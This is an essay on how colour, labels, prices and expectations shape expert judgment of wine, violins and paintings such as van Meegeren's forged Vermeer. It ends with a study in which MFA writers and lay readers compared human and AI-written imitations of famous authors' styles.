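### Delicacy with the eyes open

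If colour makes people smell fruit that isn't in the wine, it interferes with Hume's delicacy, which includes identifying each ingredient exactly. Sancho's kinsmen would have been much less impressive if they had tasted leather in every cask with a leather strap on the outside. On the hostile reading of the experiments, experts do something similar, and their apparent delicacy is partly knowledge of what to expect.

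The attention explanation reflects less badly on the tasters. If a red colour leads a taster to notice faint cherry in a white wine and pay less attention to the lemon, he has detected a real ingredient, as the kinsmen did. But he has misjudged the proportions, which Hume expects a practised critic to get right.

The New Zealand experiment suggests that a taster can have a delicate nose and still be swayed by colour. The experts recognised the dyed Chardonnay better when the glass hid its colour, so they made less use of what they could smell when they could see the wine. An organiser who wants to measure delicacy should therefore use opaque glasses, because otherwise a taster may score well by looking at the wine or badly because it has been dyed.

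These experiments provide much less evidence about whether experts can judge a wine's quality. Morrot and colleagues asked only about smells, as did Parr and colleagues. A taster could wrongly report smelling cherries and still correctly prefer the better of two wines. In one study that asked wine professionals about quality, seeing the colour did not greatly influence their judgments overall, but it did affect how they judged wines at the top and bottom of the range.

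Judges sometimes have good reason to consider colour. People enjoy looking at wine, and a brown tinge in a young white can be a sign that it has spoiled. A competition could have its judges score a wine's smell and taste from black glasses first, then score its appearance separately in clear glasses. The organisers could then decide openly how much colour should count.

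## Labels, prices and places of origin

Frédéric Brochet, one of the researchers who served white wine dyed red, also gave 57 people the same middling red Bordeaux twice, a week apart, changing only the label. One label called it a table wine, at the time the lowest category of French wine, and the other called it a *grand cru classé*, a wine from one of Bordeaux's officially ranked estates.

Brochet's own account of the test, *Chemical Object Representation in the Field of Consciousness*, is a prize application based on his doctoral research, not a peer-reviewed paper. But he and Gil Morrot also published the test in a peer-reviewed journal, *OENO One*, as the research article *Influence of the context on the perception of wine*. According to that article, the tasters were French oenology students. They knew more about wine than most drinkers do, but they weren't yet experts.

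Fifty-two of the 57 students gave the supposed grand cru the higher mark. If the label had made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in ten billion tries. Brochet's word counts show that the students' comments changed too.

| Word | Labelled grand cru | Labelled table wine |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 12 |
| Woody | 28 | 2 |
| Round | 16 | 0 |
| Balanced | 36 | 19 |
| Complex | 16 | 6 |
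| Weak | 9 | 27 |
| Fault | 8 | 19 |
| Unbalanced | 1 | 5 |
| Simple | 0 | 3 |

"Woody" is the most revealing word because it describes a flavour rather than just praising the wine. Expensive Bordeaux usually ages in oak barrels, so the students had reason to expect oak in a grand cru. They reported it far more often when the wine was labelled grand cru, although the wine was the same.

Brochet's counts show a milder change than he describes when he says that "complex" replaced "simple" and "balanced" replaced "unbalanced". Even when the students thought they had a table wine, they wrote "balanced" 19 times and "unbalanced" only five. Some of those 19 may have been complaints, though, because a count of "balanced" would include "not balanced", and the students used "not" 56 times about the table wine and 35 times about the grand cru.

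### Three things a label can do

A label could produce these results in three ways. It may have changed the experience, so that the students enjoyed the wine more when they thought it was a grand cru. It may have changed only their reports, if the wine tasted the same to them both times but few wanted to give a grand cru a poor mark. Or the students may have used the label as evidence of quality. Ranked estates have a reputation for good wine, and a taster who knows his palate is unreliable has some reason to take that into account.

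The third effect can be large even when the taster reasons perfectly, without snobbery or dishonesty. Suppose a judge's scores have an error of 3.6 points, like those of Hodgson's typical judge at the California State Fair. Suppose also that the true scores of grands crus average 92, with a standard deviation of 3.6. If a grand cru tastes like an 86 to him, the label and his palate are equally informative, so his best estimate is halfway between them, at 89. If the same wine had been labelled as a table wine, a class whose true scores average 82 with the same spread, his best estimate would have been 84, five points lower.

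The judge would be right to answer 89 if someone asked how good the wine was, but not if they asked how much he had enjoyed it. The score would be less useful than it looks to a buyer who can read the label, because it already reflects the estate's reputation and the buyer may count that reputation again.

Brochet and Morrot conclude that the flavour the students perceived had changed, and that tasters can't separate what they sense from what they know. They may be right, but the marks and written comments could be much the same under all three explanations.

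### Before the first sip or after it

One way to separate the explanations is to vary when people learn the information. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which Lee, Frederick and Ariely gave people beer with added vinegar. Some learned about the vinegar before tasting the beer, and others after tasting it but before rating it. Those who knew in advance gave significantly lower ratings.

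If the drinkers had merely used the vinegar as evidence against the beer, or felt they ought to dislike it, the news should have lowered their ratings about equally whether they heard it before or after tasting. The difference suggests that the news affected how the beer tasted to them. This isn't quite conclusive, because someone who has already decided he likes a beer may be reluctant to change his mind.

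In *When Does the Price Affect the Taste?*, Almenberg and Dreber (2012) told people a high or low price for a wine either before or after they tasted it. Disclosing the high price beforehand raised ratings considerably, but only among women. Disclosing the low price did not lower ratings. Almenberg and Dreber concluded that hosts can safely tell guests what a bottle cost, but they drew no conclusions about wine judges.

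The higher ratings after an early disclosure are better explained by a change in the tasters' experience than by a change only in what they reported. But the effect appeared only in women, and it should be replicated before anyone relies on it, especially since there is no obvious reason why men wouldn't show it too.

### Tasting in a scanner

In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008), Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 people, who were not wine experts, while they tasted what they believed were different wines. Some were the same wine presented at two prices, such as $5 and $45 a bottle. The volunteers reported more pleasure when the stated price was higher, and the scans showed more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that many neuroscientists associate with experienced pleasure.

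Baba Shiv, one of the researchers, said in a statement from Stanford (2008) that price "can actually affect real quality". The scans make it less likely that the volunteers were only being polite, since their brain activity changed while they were tasting and not just when they gave their ratings. But the scans don't show that the wine tasted different to them. A person may be pleased to be drinking something expensive, and that pleasure could appear in the same part of the brain.

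A later experiment gives this doubt some support. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, scanned 30 healthy volunteers as they sipped identical wines through a tube at stated prices from €3 to €18. Activity in parts of the brain's valuation system, which responds to many kinds of reward, partly accounted for the effect of price on the ratings. Seventeen of the volunteers also did a task in which they could win money. The more strongly a volunteer's valuation system responded to the money, the more strongly it tended to respond to price when they drank the wine. Schmidt and colleagues warn against inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region that is active in many different tasks.

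The volunteers rated the wines 4.19 on average when the stated price was €3 and 5.21 when it was €18. This is a moderate effect, roughly 0.6 of the standard deviation of individual ratings after allowing for the wine, the price and the person. A volunteer's rating therefore varied more from sip to sip than between the two prices. Whether the volunteers had to pay for the wine made no detectable difference.

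Brain scans can't easily show whether people treat price as evidence of a wine's quality, because evidence may itself change the experience of tasting. Antonio Rangel, another of the 2008 researchers, argues in Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* that people are right to think that price and quality go together, so it is natural for the brain to consider price when judging a wine's taste. To make price uninformative about quality, an experimenter could tell tasters that a coin toss had decided which price went with which glass. If the higher price still raised their ratings, they couldn't be using it as evidence, at least not sensibly.

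### Whether cheap labels hurt or expensive ones help

Schmidt and colleagues also had the volunteers rate the wines without prices a week after the scan. The average was 5.03, close to the ratings for the same wines at €18 and well above those at €3. The researchers concluded that low prices had reduced enjoyment of the wine more than high prices had increased it. The comparison is somewhat unreliable because the blind tasting was on another day and outside the scanner. If people enjoy wine less while lying in a scanner with a tube in their mouths, the right baseline would be lower than 5.03, and the high price would have increased enjoyment more than it seems.

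Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, reached a similar conclusion without using false prices. He poured each person two glasses from identical bottles, one with its price tag and label showing and the other in a paper bag, and asked which wine they preferred. Of the 35 people offered a $5 wine, 26 per cent chose the glass from the visible bottle, compared with 59 per cent of the 18 offered a $50 wine.

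The participants were mostly economists at Berkeley, and Goldstein presents the experiment as a pilot. The low price clearly put people off, but 18 people are too few to show that the high price had a weaker effect. The high price had the larger effect on another of his measures, the amount people would pay. They would pay $4.78 more for the $50 wine when it was visible than when it was in a bag, but only $2.19 less for the $5 wine.

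Goldstein also gave people no way to say they liked both wines equally, which he considers perhaps the most serious problem with the design. Someone who could taste no difference might reasonably treat the price as evidence and pick the wine from the $50 bottle, so his choice would not show that it tasted better to him.

By contrast, Almenberg and Dreber found that high prices had an effect and low ones did not. *Price Information Influences the Subjective Experience of Wine* (2021) reports a similar result from a tasting in which 140 members of the public tried a cheap, a medium and an expensive wine with true, false or no prices. A falsely high price made the cheap wine seem more pleasant, but a falsely low price did not make the expensive wine seem less pleasant. The false prices didn't change how intense the wines seemed, which suggests that price affects how much people like a wine more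 than how strong it tastes.

People's usual spending may explain some of the disagreement, because they judge a price against what they expect. Goldstein's participants typically paid about $15 for a bottle. The experiments all show that price can influence ordinary drinkers' ratings, but they differ on which prices do so. None tested whether price has the same effect on professional judges.

### Guessing which wine comes from New Jersey

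*Nothing Good Ever Came from New Jersey* (Ashton, 2014) reports three tastings of red wines from New Jersey and California, which has a much stronger reputation for wine. In the first two, the tasters knew only the colour of the wines. Wine club members enjoyed the wines from both states about equally in the first tasting, as did experienced wine professionals in the second.

In the third, Ashton told the tasters that some of the wines came from New Jersey, but not which. Tasters who believed a wine came from New Jersey now rated it lower than those who believed it was Californian, and the wine's actual origin made no difference.

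Bodington describes this as an experiment in which the judges received false information about each wine's origin. Being told an origin differs from guessing it, because tasters who guess may base the guess on how much they like the wine. A man who finds a wine thin and sour may decide that it must be one of the New Jersey bottles. His low opinion would then have caused his belief about the origin. The guess would still show a prejudice against New Jersey, but that prejudice would not have affected his opinion of the wine.

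Ashton interprets the result as an effect of expectations on enjoyment, and the price experiments make that plausible. To establish it, he would have needed to assign the origins at random, as Plassmann and colleagues could do with prices. The professionals had no general preference for the Californian wines when they couldn't see the labels, but New Jersey wasn't mentioned at their tasting, so their result doesn't show that expectations about origin influence them too.

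### Expensive wine without the price tag

Rangel's defence of using price as evidence depends on expensive wine being better. Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people who don't know the price enjoy expensive wine more than cheaper wine. They used 6,175 ratings of 523 wines by 506 volunteers at 17 tastings in the United States. Neither the tasters nor the people serving knew anything about a wine except its colour. The prices ran from $1.65 to $150. Tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4.

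About 12 per cent of the volunteers, roughly 60 people, had some wine training, such as a sommelier course. Goldstein and colleagues call them experts, though the term covers a wide range of experience. The researchers fitted a straight line relating each group's ratings to the logarithm of the price, so a rise from $5 to $10 counts the same as a rise from $50 to $100.

For people without training, the slope was −0.048. A wine that costs ten times as much is 2.3 units higher on the logarithmic scale, so the model predicts a rating 0.11 lower, or about four points on a 100-point scale. For people with training, the slope was +0.090, and the same difference in price predicts a rating about seven points higher.

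The difference between trained and untrained tasters is unlikely to be chance (*p* = .015), but the evidence that trained tasters enjoy expensive wine more is weaker (*p* = .095). Price and training together explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, so price barely helped predict whether a particular person, trained or not, would enjoy a particular wine.

Most of the bottles were also cheaper than the range of prices suggests. When Goldstein and colleagues removed the cheapest tenth and the most expensive tenth, the rest cost between $6 and $15. The two groups' opposite slopes became steeper in this narrower range, so a few famous bottles can't have produced them.

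This weakens Rangel's defence as it applies to ordinary drinkers. Price may help them predict what trained tasters will admire, but it is not evidence that they will enjoy the wine themselves. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that ordinary drinkers may get little from expert ratings for the same reason. In Analytis and colleagues' study of Bordeaux ratings, however, critics predicted amateurs' preferences slightly better than other amateurs did, though those amateurs were enthusiasts who could generally see the label.

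Goldstein and colleagues couldn't tell whether training had changed people's taste or had attracted people who already liked such wines. Hume would expect practice to have changed their taste at least somewhat. An experimenter could find out by testing people before and after a course, alongside applicants still waiting for a place.

### What remains in a blind tasting

Blind competitions hide a wine's price, label, capsule and cork, so judges cannot reward a famous name unless they recognise the wine or guess its origin, as Ashton's tasters tried to do. Bodington lists several other influences that hiding these details does not remove.

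The scoring system may also affect the scores judges give. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine sets the thresholds for bronze, silver and gold at 80, 85 and 90 points. Bodington and a colleague examined about 8,400 scores given under this system and found that unusually many fell just below the thresholds. Judges may be choosing the medal first and then a number to match. An 89 would then mean "not a gold", and judges would see a much bigger difference between 89 and 90 than between 88 and 89. If a second judge gives the same wine 91, the average is 90 and the wine wins gold, even though the first judge had decided against it.

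Experiments in the 1950s found that a wine's position in the tasting order could also affect its rating, with a bias connected to being tasted first. Mantonakis and colleagues later found that people who knew a lot about wine were more prone than novices to favour the first or last wine they tasted. Some judges report scoring the first wine and then rating the rest relative to it, so a chance error in the first score could affect the whole flight.

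An organiser can keep these errors from becoming a shared bias by giving each judge a different random order. Averaging the judges' scores will then reduce the effect of order, although the individual judges will be no more accurate.

Temperature and contact with air can change the wine itself. Judges who drink from the same bottle at the same time taste the wine in the same condition, but judges at another competition may taste it in a different one. This may be another reason why Hodgson found so little agreement between competitions.

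Hiding the label doesn't remove commercial pressure either. Judges have told Bodington that competition officials asked them to award more gold medals, to please the wineries and encourage them to enter again. He knows of no published analysis of how much this affects results. If a judge responds by raising every score equally, more wines will get a medal, but their order won't change.

Judges in a "blind" tasting may still have printed details of each wine in front of them, as they do on the forms at the California State Fair. A judge may need some of these details, since a sweet wine isn't faulty if the maker meant it to be sweet. But he may also mark a wine down before tasting it because he thinks the grape is ordinary or the vintage has a poor reputation. Bodington considers it debatable whether such judging is blind, and the effect of the forms remains untested. The fair could measure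 it by leaving the details off a random half of the forms and comparing the scores.

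## Old violins and a forged Vermeer

Wine judges face some difficulties that judges in other arts don't. Alcohol dulls their palates, and each mouthful is gone before they can compare it with the next. A violinist can switch between two instruments as often as she likes without dulling her hearing. The acoustics researcher Claudia Fritz and the violin maker Joseph Curtin tested whether experienced players prefer violins by Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù" when they can't see what they are playing. These violins, made in Cremona about 300 years ago, are the most prized of all.

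### Welders' goggles in a hotel room

Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, in *Preferences among old and new violins* (2012), describe a test they ran during a violin competition in Indianapolis in 2010. Twenty-one violinists, nearly all professionals, tried two Stradivaris, a Guarneri and three new violins. The three old violins were together worth about $10 million, roughly 100 times as much as the new ones. The players wore darkened welders' goggles in a dimly lit hotel room, and a dab of scent under each chinrest masked any telltale smell. The researcher who laid out the violins also wore goggles, to avoid giving the players clues.

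Each player first compared ten pairs of violins, spending a minute on each instrument. Every pair contained one old violin and one new one, though the players didn't know this, and one pair came up twice. The researchers then laid all six violins on a bed and gave the player 20 minutes to pick the one they would most like to take home.

Thirteen of the 21 players picked a new violin, and eight of those thirteen picked the same one. Only one player picked the older Stradivari, and six volunteered that it was their least favourite. This doesn't establish that violinists prefer new instruments, because 21 people choosing at random would pick 13 or more new violins about one time in five. But if the old violins had been better to play by anything close to the difference in price, the players should have noticed.

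They couldn't tell which violins were old, either. When the researchers asked where their chosen violin came from, seven players had no idea, seven guessed wrong and three guessed right. John Soloninka, who took part, wrote in a comment on National Geographic's *Violinists can’t tell the difference between Stradivarius violins and new ones* (2012) that he had expected to hear the difference but could not.

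Only 11 players made the same choice both times they were given the repeated pair, which is about what coin tosses would produce. With so few players, the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 74 per cent, so violinists may be no less consistent than the average wine judge, whose rate is about 67 per cent. Fritz and colleagues suggest that a minute with each violin was too short, or that the violins may have been about equally good, which would make a forced choice close to random.

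Hume would have expected judges to have trouble with instruments so close in merit. A fairer test of his account would include some bad violins. Fritz and colleagues quote the physicist Gabriel Weinreich, who claimed that any experienced player can tell a student violin from a decent professional one or a fine solo instrument in about 30 seconds, and that players would agree completely. An experiment with six excellent violins can't test Weinreich's claim, which is close to Bodington's vinegar axiom.

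### A concert hall near Paris

Many violinists objected to the experiment. "You don’t test a Ferrari in a parking lot," one said, according to National Geographic's *Stradivarius Violins Aren’t Better Than New Ones* (2014). Others said the old violins were poor examples or badly adjusted, that only top soloists can get the best out of a Stradivari, and that even they may need years to do it. Curtin and Fritz, in *Response to criticisms of Preferences among old and new violins*, reply that players shopping for a violin do reject instruments after a few minutes. They also quote a comment that players expect more from a famous old violin and so work at it longer, which would make it seem to need more time.

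Curtin recalls in *Stradivari in Paris* that Hugues Borsarello, a French soloist who loves old Italian violins, was exasperated by the study and telephoned Fritz to propose a better one. Borsarello and the dealer Thierry Ghasarossian found the old violins for it. Ghasarossian looked after these and Curtin looked after the new ones. Neither could handle the other's instruments unsupervised, which was a sensible precaution because Curtin makes new violins himself.

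Fritz, Curtin and their collaborators published the players' results in 2014 as *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*.

| | Indianapolis, 2010 | Paris, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 21, mostly professionals | 10 renowned soloists |
| Old violins | 3 | 6 |
| New violins | 3 | 6 |
| Place | Hotel room | Rehearsal room, then a 300-seat concert hall |
| Time per player | One hour | Two sessions of 75 minutes |
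| Players who chose a new violin | 13 | 6 |
| Correct guesses about age | 3 of 10 | About half of 64 |

The soloists had to choose a violin to replace their own on an imaginary concert tour. They could compare the test violins with their own and play with piano accompaniment, and in the hall they could ask a trusted listener for advice. According to The Strad's *blind tested soloists unable to tell stradivarius violins from modern instruments*, one new violin was the first choice of four soloists and the second choice of four more, while the other two rejected it.

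The soloists' guesses about age are stronger evidence than the guesses from Indianapolis because there were more of them. If the soloists had been right 70 per cent of the time, like the people who told red wine from white by smell, about 45 of their 64 guesses would have been correct. They had only 30 seconds with each violin, and *Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin* (2014), an article on Violinist.com, calls this a "guessing game". But the players in Indianapolis did no better, even though they had spent up to 20 minutes choosing the violin whose origin they then guessed.

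The second experiment largely answers the objections about the room and the players. It answers the objection about time less well, since the soloists had two and a half hours with the violins rather than years. The choice of instruments is also still a problem, because the researchers used blind trials to pick six new violins from 15 but six old ones from only nine, so the new violins had to beat more competitors. The results show that a soloist can find a new violin as good as many Stradivaris, but not that today's makers are generally better than Stradivari was.

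### Steady players who disagree

Three of the Paris soloists ranked the same Stradivari first, and four others rejected it outright. These could be split tastes or noise.

Repeated trials by other researchers suggest that violinists have stable but differing tastes. *Effect of Task Constraints on the Perceptual Evaluation of Violins* (Saitis, Scavone and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment by the same team, in which skilled violinists ranked a set of violins five times, then repeated the whole task several days later. Each player was consistent, but the players disagreed considerably with one another. In wine tasting, by contrast, most of the disagreement seems to be noise.

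In a second experiment, violinists broadly agreed that they wanted a rich sound above all, but they disagreed about which violins had it. Saitis and colleagues suspected that the players were testing for richness in different ways, so they had 16 players judge it by playing the same eight notes on each violin's lowest string, and compared the results with judgments based on a whole passage from a concerto. The players were more consistent and agreed more with one another when they played only the eight notes.

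Some of what looks like a difference in taste may therefore come from people using the same word for different things, as Hume said critics do with "elegance". A narrower question, such as how a violin sounds over eight notes, reduces this problem but leaves out part of what makes a violin good.

### What the audience heard

Defenders of old violins say the instruments carry in a large hall even when they seem quiet to the player. Fritz, Curtin and colleagues tested this in *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (2017), with 55 experienced listeners near Paris and 82 people at an instrument exhibition in New York. Soloists in goggles played behind a screen that let the sound through. Each of three new violins was compared with each of three Stradivaris, and the listeners heard every pair at least twice.

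Both audiences thought the new violins projected better, meaning they were easier to hear at a distance. The New York audience also said which violin they preferred, and generally chose the new ones. The soloists there shared the audience's preferences in almost 90 per cent of cases.

The comparison was again uneven. In New York, the researchers chose the new violins from 15 submitted by makers, using blind trials, but took two of the three Stradivaris because no others were available. In Paris, they included a Stradivari that the soloists had ranked ninth of the 12 violins, mainly because it was the loudest of the old ones.

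Loudness may also have affected the preferences. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* questions live tests because they don't match the instruments' volume or allow for listeners forgetting what they heard. According to the paper, blind tests with recordings, in which listeners can switch back and forth, have favoured Stradivari. Curtin reports that people who listened to recordings of the Paris test agreed with the audience in the hall, but that test was about projection, so it doesn't show which violins people prefer at equal volume.

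Whether volume should count depends on the player's role. A soloist has to be heard over an orchestra, so a louder violin is better for her, up to a point, while a player at the back of the second violins has to blend in.

Near the end of the Paris session, seven soloists each played a violin with the orchestra, and the listeners guessed whether it was old or new. The soloists were secretly using their own violins, so they needed no time to get used to them. The 39 listeners who guessed every time were right in 122 of 273 guesses, or 45 per cent.

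The listeners weren't guessing at random, though. Curtin says about 84 per cent of them thought the first violin, an old one, was new, and about 76 per cent thought the second, a new one, was old. They may have shared a mistaken idea of what an old violin sounds like. The researchers could recognise this shared error only because they knew the violins' ages. If they had asked whether the first violin was good and 84 per cent had said yes, the same agreement would have looked like expertise.

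### The Supper at Emmaus

Fritz and colleagues note that experts identify a violin's maker from the instrument's appearance and history. Nobody authenticates a Stradivari by playing it, so the violin trade separates attribution (deciding who made something) from evaluation (deciding how good it is). With paintings, the same expert often does both by looking at the canvas.

In 1937, a lawyer who claimed to represent a Dutch family's estate showed a large painting of Christ and his disciples at Emmaus to the art historian Abraham Bredius. Bredius, who was 83, soon attributed it to Vermeer in the *Burlington Magazine*, according to Essential Vermeer, a website about the painter. ArtBabble's *Van Meegerens Fake Vermeers* adds that he called it Vermeer's crowning masterpiece. The Museum Boymans in Rotterdam bought it the same year.

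The real painter was Han van Meegeren, a Dutchman whose own work critics had dismissed. After the war, the authorities arrested him for selling another supposed Vermeer to Hermann Göring, and he confessed to forging both pictures and several more.

The confession alone was poor evidence, because van Meegeren had a reason to lie: cheating Göring was a much lesser crime than selling him a national treasure. In 1945, van Meegeren painted a new biblical scene in the same style, which showed that he could have made the earlier paintings but not that he had. The paint in the earlier works was better evidence, because chemists found that it contained a synthetic resin, a kind of plastic unknown before the twentieth century. CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting* describes later analysis that also found pigments unavailable in Vermeer's day.

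### Why the specialists believed it

Bredius's record was a good reason to trust him. In 1889, he had recognised *The Allegory of Faith*, now in the Metropolitan Museum in New York, as a Vermeer when it carried another painter's name. That success may also have made the forgery easier to believe. Vermeer mostly painted domestic scenes, so a large biblical picture should have looked odd, but Bredius had already been right about one unexpected religious Vermeer.

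Specialists also had few certain Vermeers to compare it with, so it was hard to say what he could not have painted. Only about 34 paintings are undisputed Vermeers today, and the critic who did most to revive his reputation in the nineteenth century had credited him with 66.

Essential Vermeer also quotes an explanation that van Meegeren had reinterpreted Vermeer in light of art inspired by Nazi ideology. A viewer in 1937 might not have noticed anything modern about the picture because it looked like other pictures of the time. If this is right, the specialists shared a bias that Hume's later generations would have had a better chance of noticing.

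Bredius's approval also influenced the museum, which bought the painting after he, the leading authority, had certified it, so its confidence was not independent of his. Once the picture was on display as a Vermeer, it could make later forgeries more convincing. Artdaily's *Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen announces new findings on Van Meegeren's forgeries* mentions five other "Vermeers" and two "Pieter de Hoochs". An expert who compared one of these with the *Emmaus* would have found a real resemblance, since the same man had painted both. Comparison, which Hume thought essential to good taste, can mislead an expert whose examples include a fake.

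### Whether a good eye for authorship is good taste

The laboratory's finding settled a question of fact about van Meegeren's picture, as the key did about the wine in Hume's story, but no chemical test can show whether the picture is any good. The canvas looked the same after the confession, so if it was beautiful in 1937, it was still beautiful in 1945.

Vermeer's name had probably inflated the praise, much as a grand cru label raised the marks the students in Bordeaux gave. But thinking less of the picture after the confession wasn't necessarily snobbish, because inventing a way of painting is a greater achievement than imitating it 270 years later. Hume also wanted critics to consider when and for whom a work was made. Learning who painted a picture can therefore justify changing one's opinion of the artist's achievement, but it's a poor reason to find the light on the tablecloth less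 beautiful. Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen's *The men at Emmaus* says that the painting, which the museum still owns, is one of the public's favourites, partly because of its story.

Experts can build a track record in attribution, although it may take a long time to find out whether they were right. Dirk Hannema, the museum director who bought the *Emmaus*, later championed several more false Vermeers. He also insisted that a windmill painting was a van Gogh, and people scorned him for it until specialists authenticated it about 25 years after his death. An outsider can count his correct and incorrect attributions, but not how often he was right about which paintings were beautiful.

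Attribution is an attractive test of taste because the two draw on some of the same abilities. An expert who can distinguish Vermeer's handling of light from a pupil's has noticed something that may matter to the quality of the picture. But he may also identify the painter from the weave of the canvas or the shape of an ear, which are almost no guide to quality. A person could become very good at attribution by learning such signs, without caring for paintings at all.

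Failure is just as hard to interpret. The Paris soloists failed to tell old violins from new, but they readily separated violins they liked from those they didn't. If age makes no consistent difference to how a violin plays, their failure isn't a fault in their taste. But it does count against any player who claims to prefer old violins for their unique sound, because that player should be able to recognise it.

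Bredius's mistake casts more doubt on his judgment of quality, because he had praised the painting as well as attributing it to Vermeer. If he was right that it ranked with Vermeer's best work, critics had dismissed van Meegeren even though he was capable of a masterpiece. If he was wrong, Vermeer's name or the taste of the time had distorted his view of its quality too. The chemistry can't show whether it was Bredius or the critics who badly misjudged van Meegeren.

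A researcher could measure how closely the two skills are related by asking the same people to name the painters of pictures whose authorship is certain, and to rate another set twice with the names hidden. If those who were best at attribution also gave the most consistent ratings, an attribution test would be a useful way to screen out careless judges. It still couldn't show that the remaining judges' ratings were right, and a similar test for violinists would have excluded most of the soloists in Paris.

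## Professional and lay readers judging fiction written by AI

Bredius believed he was looking at a Vermeer, so we can't tell how much of his praise was for the picture and how much for the name. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed readers pairs of short prose passages, one by a person and one by an AI model, and asked them to choose between them without saying which was which. Professionally trained and lay readers judged the same pairs.

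The trained readers were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

People and models both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Haruki Murakami and Ernest Hemingway. For each passage, both received 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage to retell in new words. The MFA writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. They also served as the trained readers, but never judged their own work.

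In the first AI condition, the researchers gave these instructions to three general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This method, prompting with examples, supplies the extracts along with the task and doesn't change the model. Three people imitated each author, producing 150 human passages, and the researchers paired each with one AI passage on the same content.

The second condition used fine-tuning, which changes the model by training it further. The researchers bought the books of 30 living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's own words. For the test, each model wrote one passage from the summary of a passage kept out of its training. The researchers paired the result with all three human versions,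 making 90 pairs.

Readers judged quality and style in separate tasks. For quality, they saw only the two passages and chose the better written one. For style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose which of the two captured its style better. They couldn't call a tie and had to explain each choice in two or three sentences. Three MFA readers judged every pair, along with 19 general readers in the prompting condition and 21 in the fine-tuning condition.

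### How fine-tuning changed the experts' preference

Readers favoured the AI passages where the odds ratio is above 1 and the human passages where it is below 1. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% |
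| General readers, quality | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% |
| MFA readers, style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 74% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because of how the researchers calculated them. If readers choose the AI passage 74 per cent of the time, the odds of choosing it are 74 to 26, or 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 26 to 74, or 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8, although readers chose the AI passage less than three times as often as the human one. The table's percentages for prompted AI come from reversing this calculation. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the MFA readers' preference for human writing over prompted AI as six- to eight-fold, but the ratio of their choices was nearer to five to two.

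MFA readers clearly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models on both quality and style, while general readers thought the AI passages were slightly better written and about as close to the author's style as the human ones. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI passages, though MFA readers preferred them strongly on style and only modestly on quality.

Fine-tuning may not account for all of the change, because the second condition used only GPT-4o and only the 30 living authors. But a few lucky passages can't explain it, since readers as a whole preferred the AI's writing for 28 of the 30 authors. The results don't show that the models are better writers than people in general. The task was to imitate another author in a few hundred words, which tests neither plot nor an original voice. The fine-tuned models had also trained on the author's complete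 works, while the human writers received 20 extracts with their instructions. The three prompted models are now old, so the MFA readers' low opinion of them may not apply to newer ones.

The MFA readers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On the quality of the prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 among MFA readers and 0.08 among general readers. For the fine-tuned passages, it was 0.67 and 0.12. The MFA readers' overall preference on the fine-tuned passages was only 58 to 42, but a kappa of 0.67 means that two of them chose the same passage about 84 per cent of the time. They therefore largely agreed on which pairs the AI had won and which it had lost.

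There were more general readers, which partly made up for their lower agreement. If kappa stands in for the correlation between two readers, the Spearman-Brown formula gives three MFA readers a combined reliability of about .68 on the quality of the prompted passages, and 19 general readers about .62. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' disagreement to diverse tastes, but it could equally be noise. To tell which, researchers would have to give the same readers some of the pairs twice.

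*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the 28 writers with 131 lay judges, counting the majority vote on each pair. The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of the prompted pairs but the AI passage in 62 per cent of the fine-tuned pairs. Lay judges preferred the AI passage in 56 per cent of the prompted pairs and 69 per cent of the fine-tuned pairs. These results do not independently confirm the experts' shift in preference, because both papers use the same writers and design.

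The papers differ on whether the gap between experts and lay readers closed after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the groups. The paper with the larger sample, 516 general readers instead of 131, is the better guide. It found that the gap in quality judgments was smaller than before but still clear (58 against 70 per cent, *p* < .0001).

### What the writers said afterwards

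A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers for an hour each. He had sent each writer 15 pairs of passages in advance. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's. The AI passage had won in all 15 pairs, which probably made the writers' reactions stronger.

Many of the writers were upset by the result, which one called "deeply distressing". Another said she had thought she was better at recognising AI writing. A third began asking what in his own work a machine couldn't mimic, and a writer who had imitated Roxane Gay, whom she admired, was left doubting her own command of language. Some attributed the result to the amount of text the models had trained on. Others pointed out that they had worked for a fee and in limited time, while a model can produce something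 polished at the first attempt.

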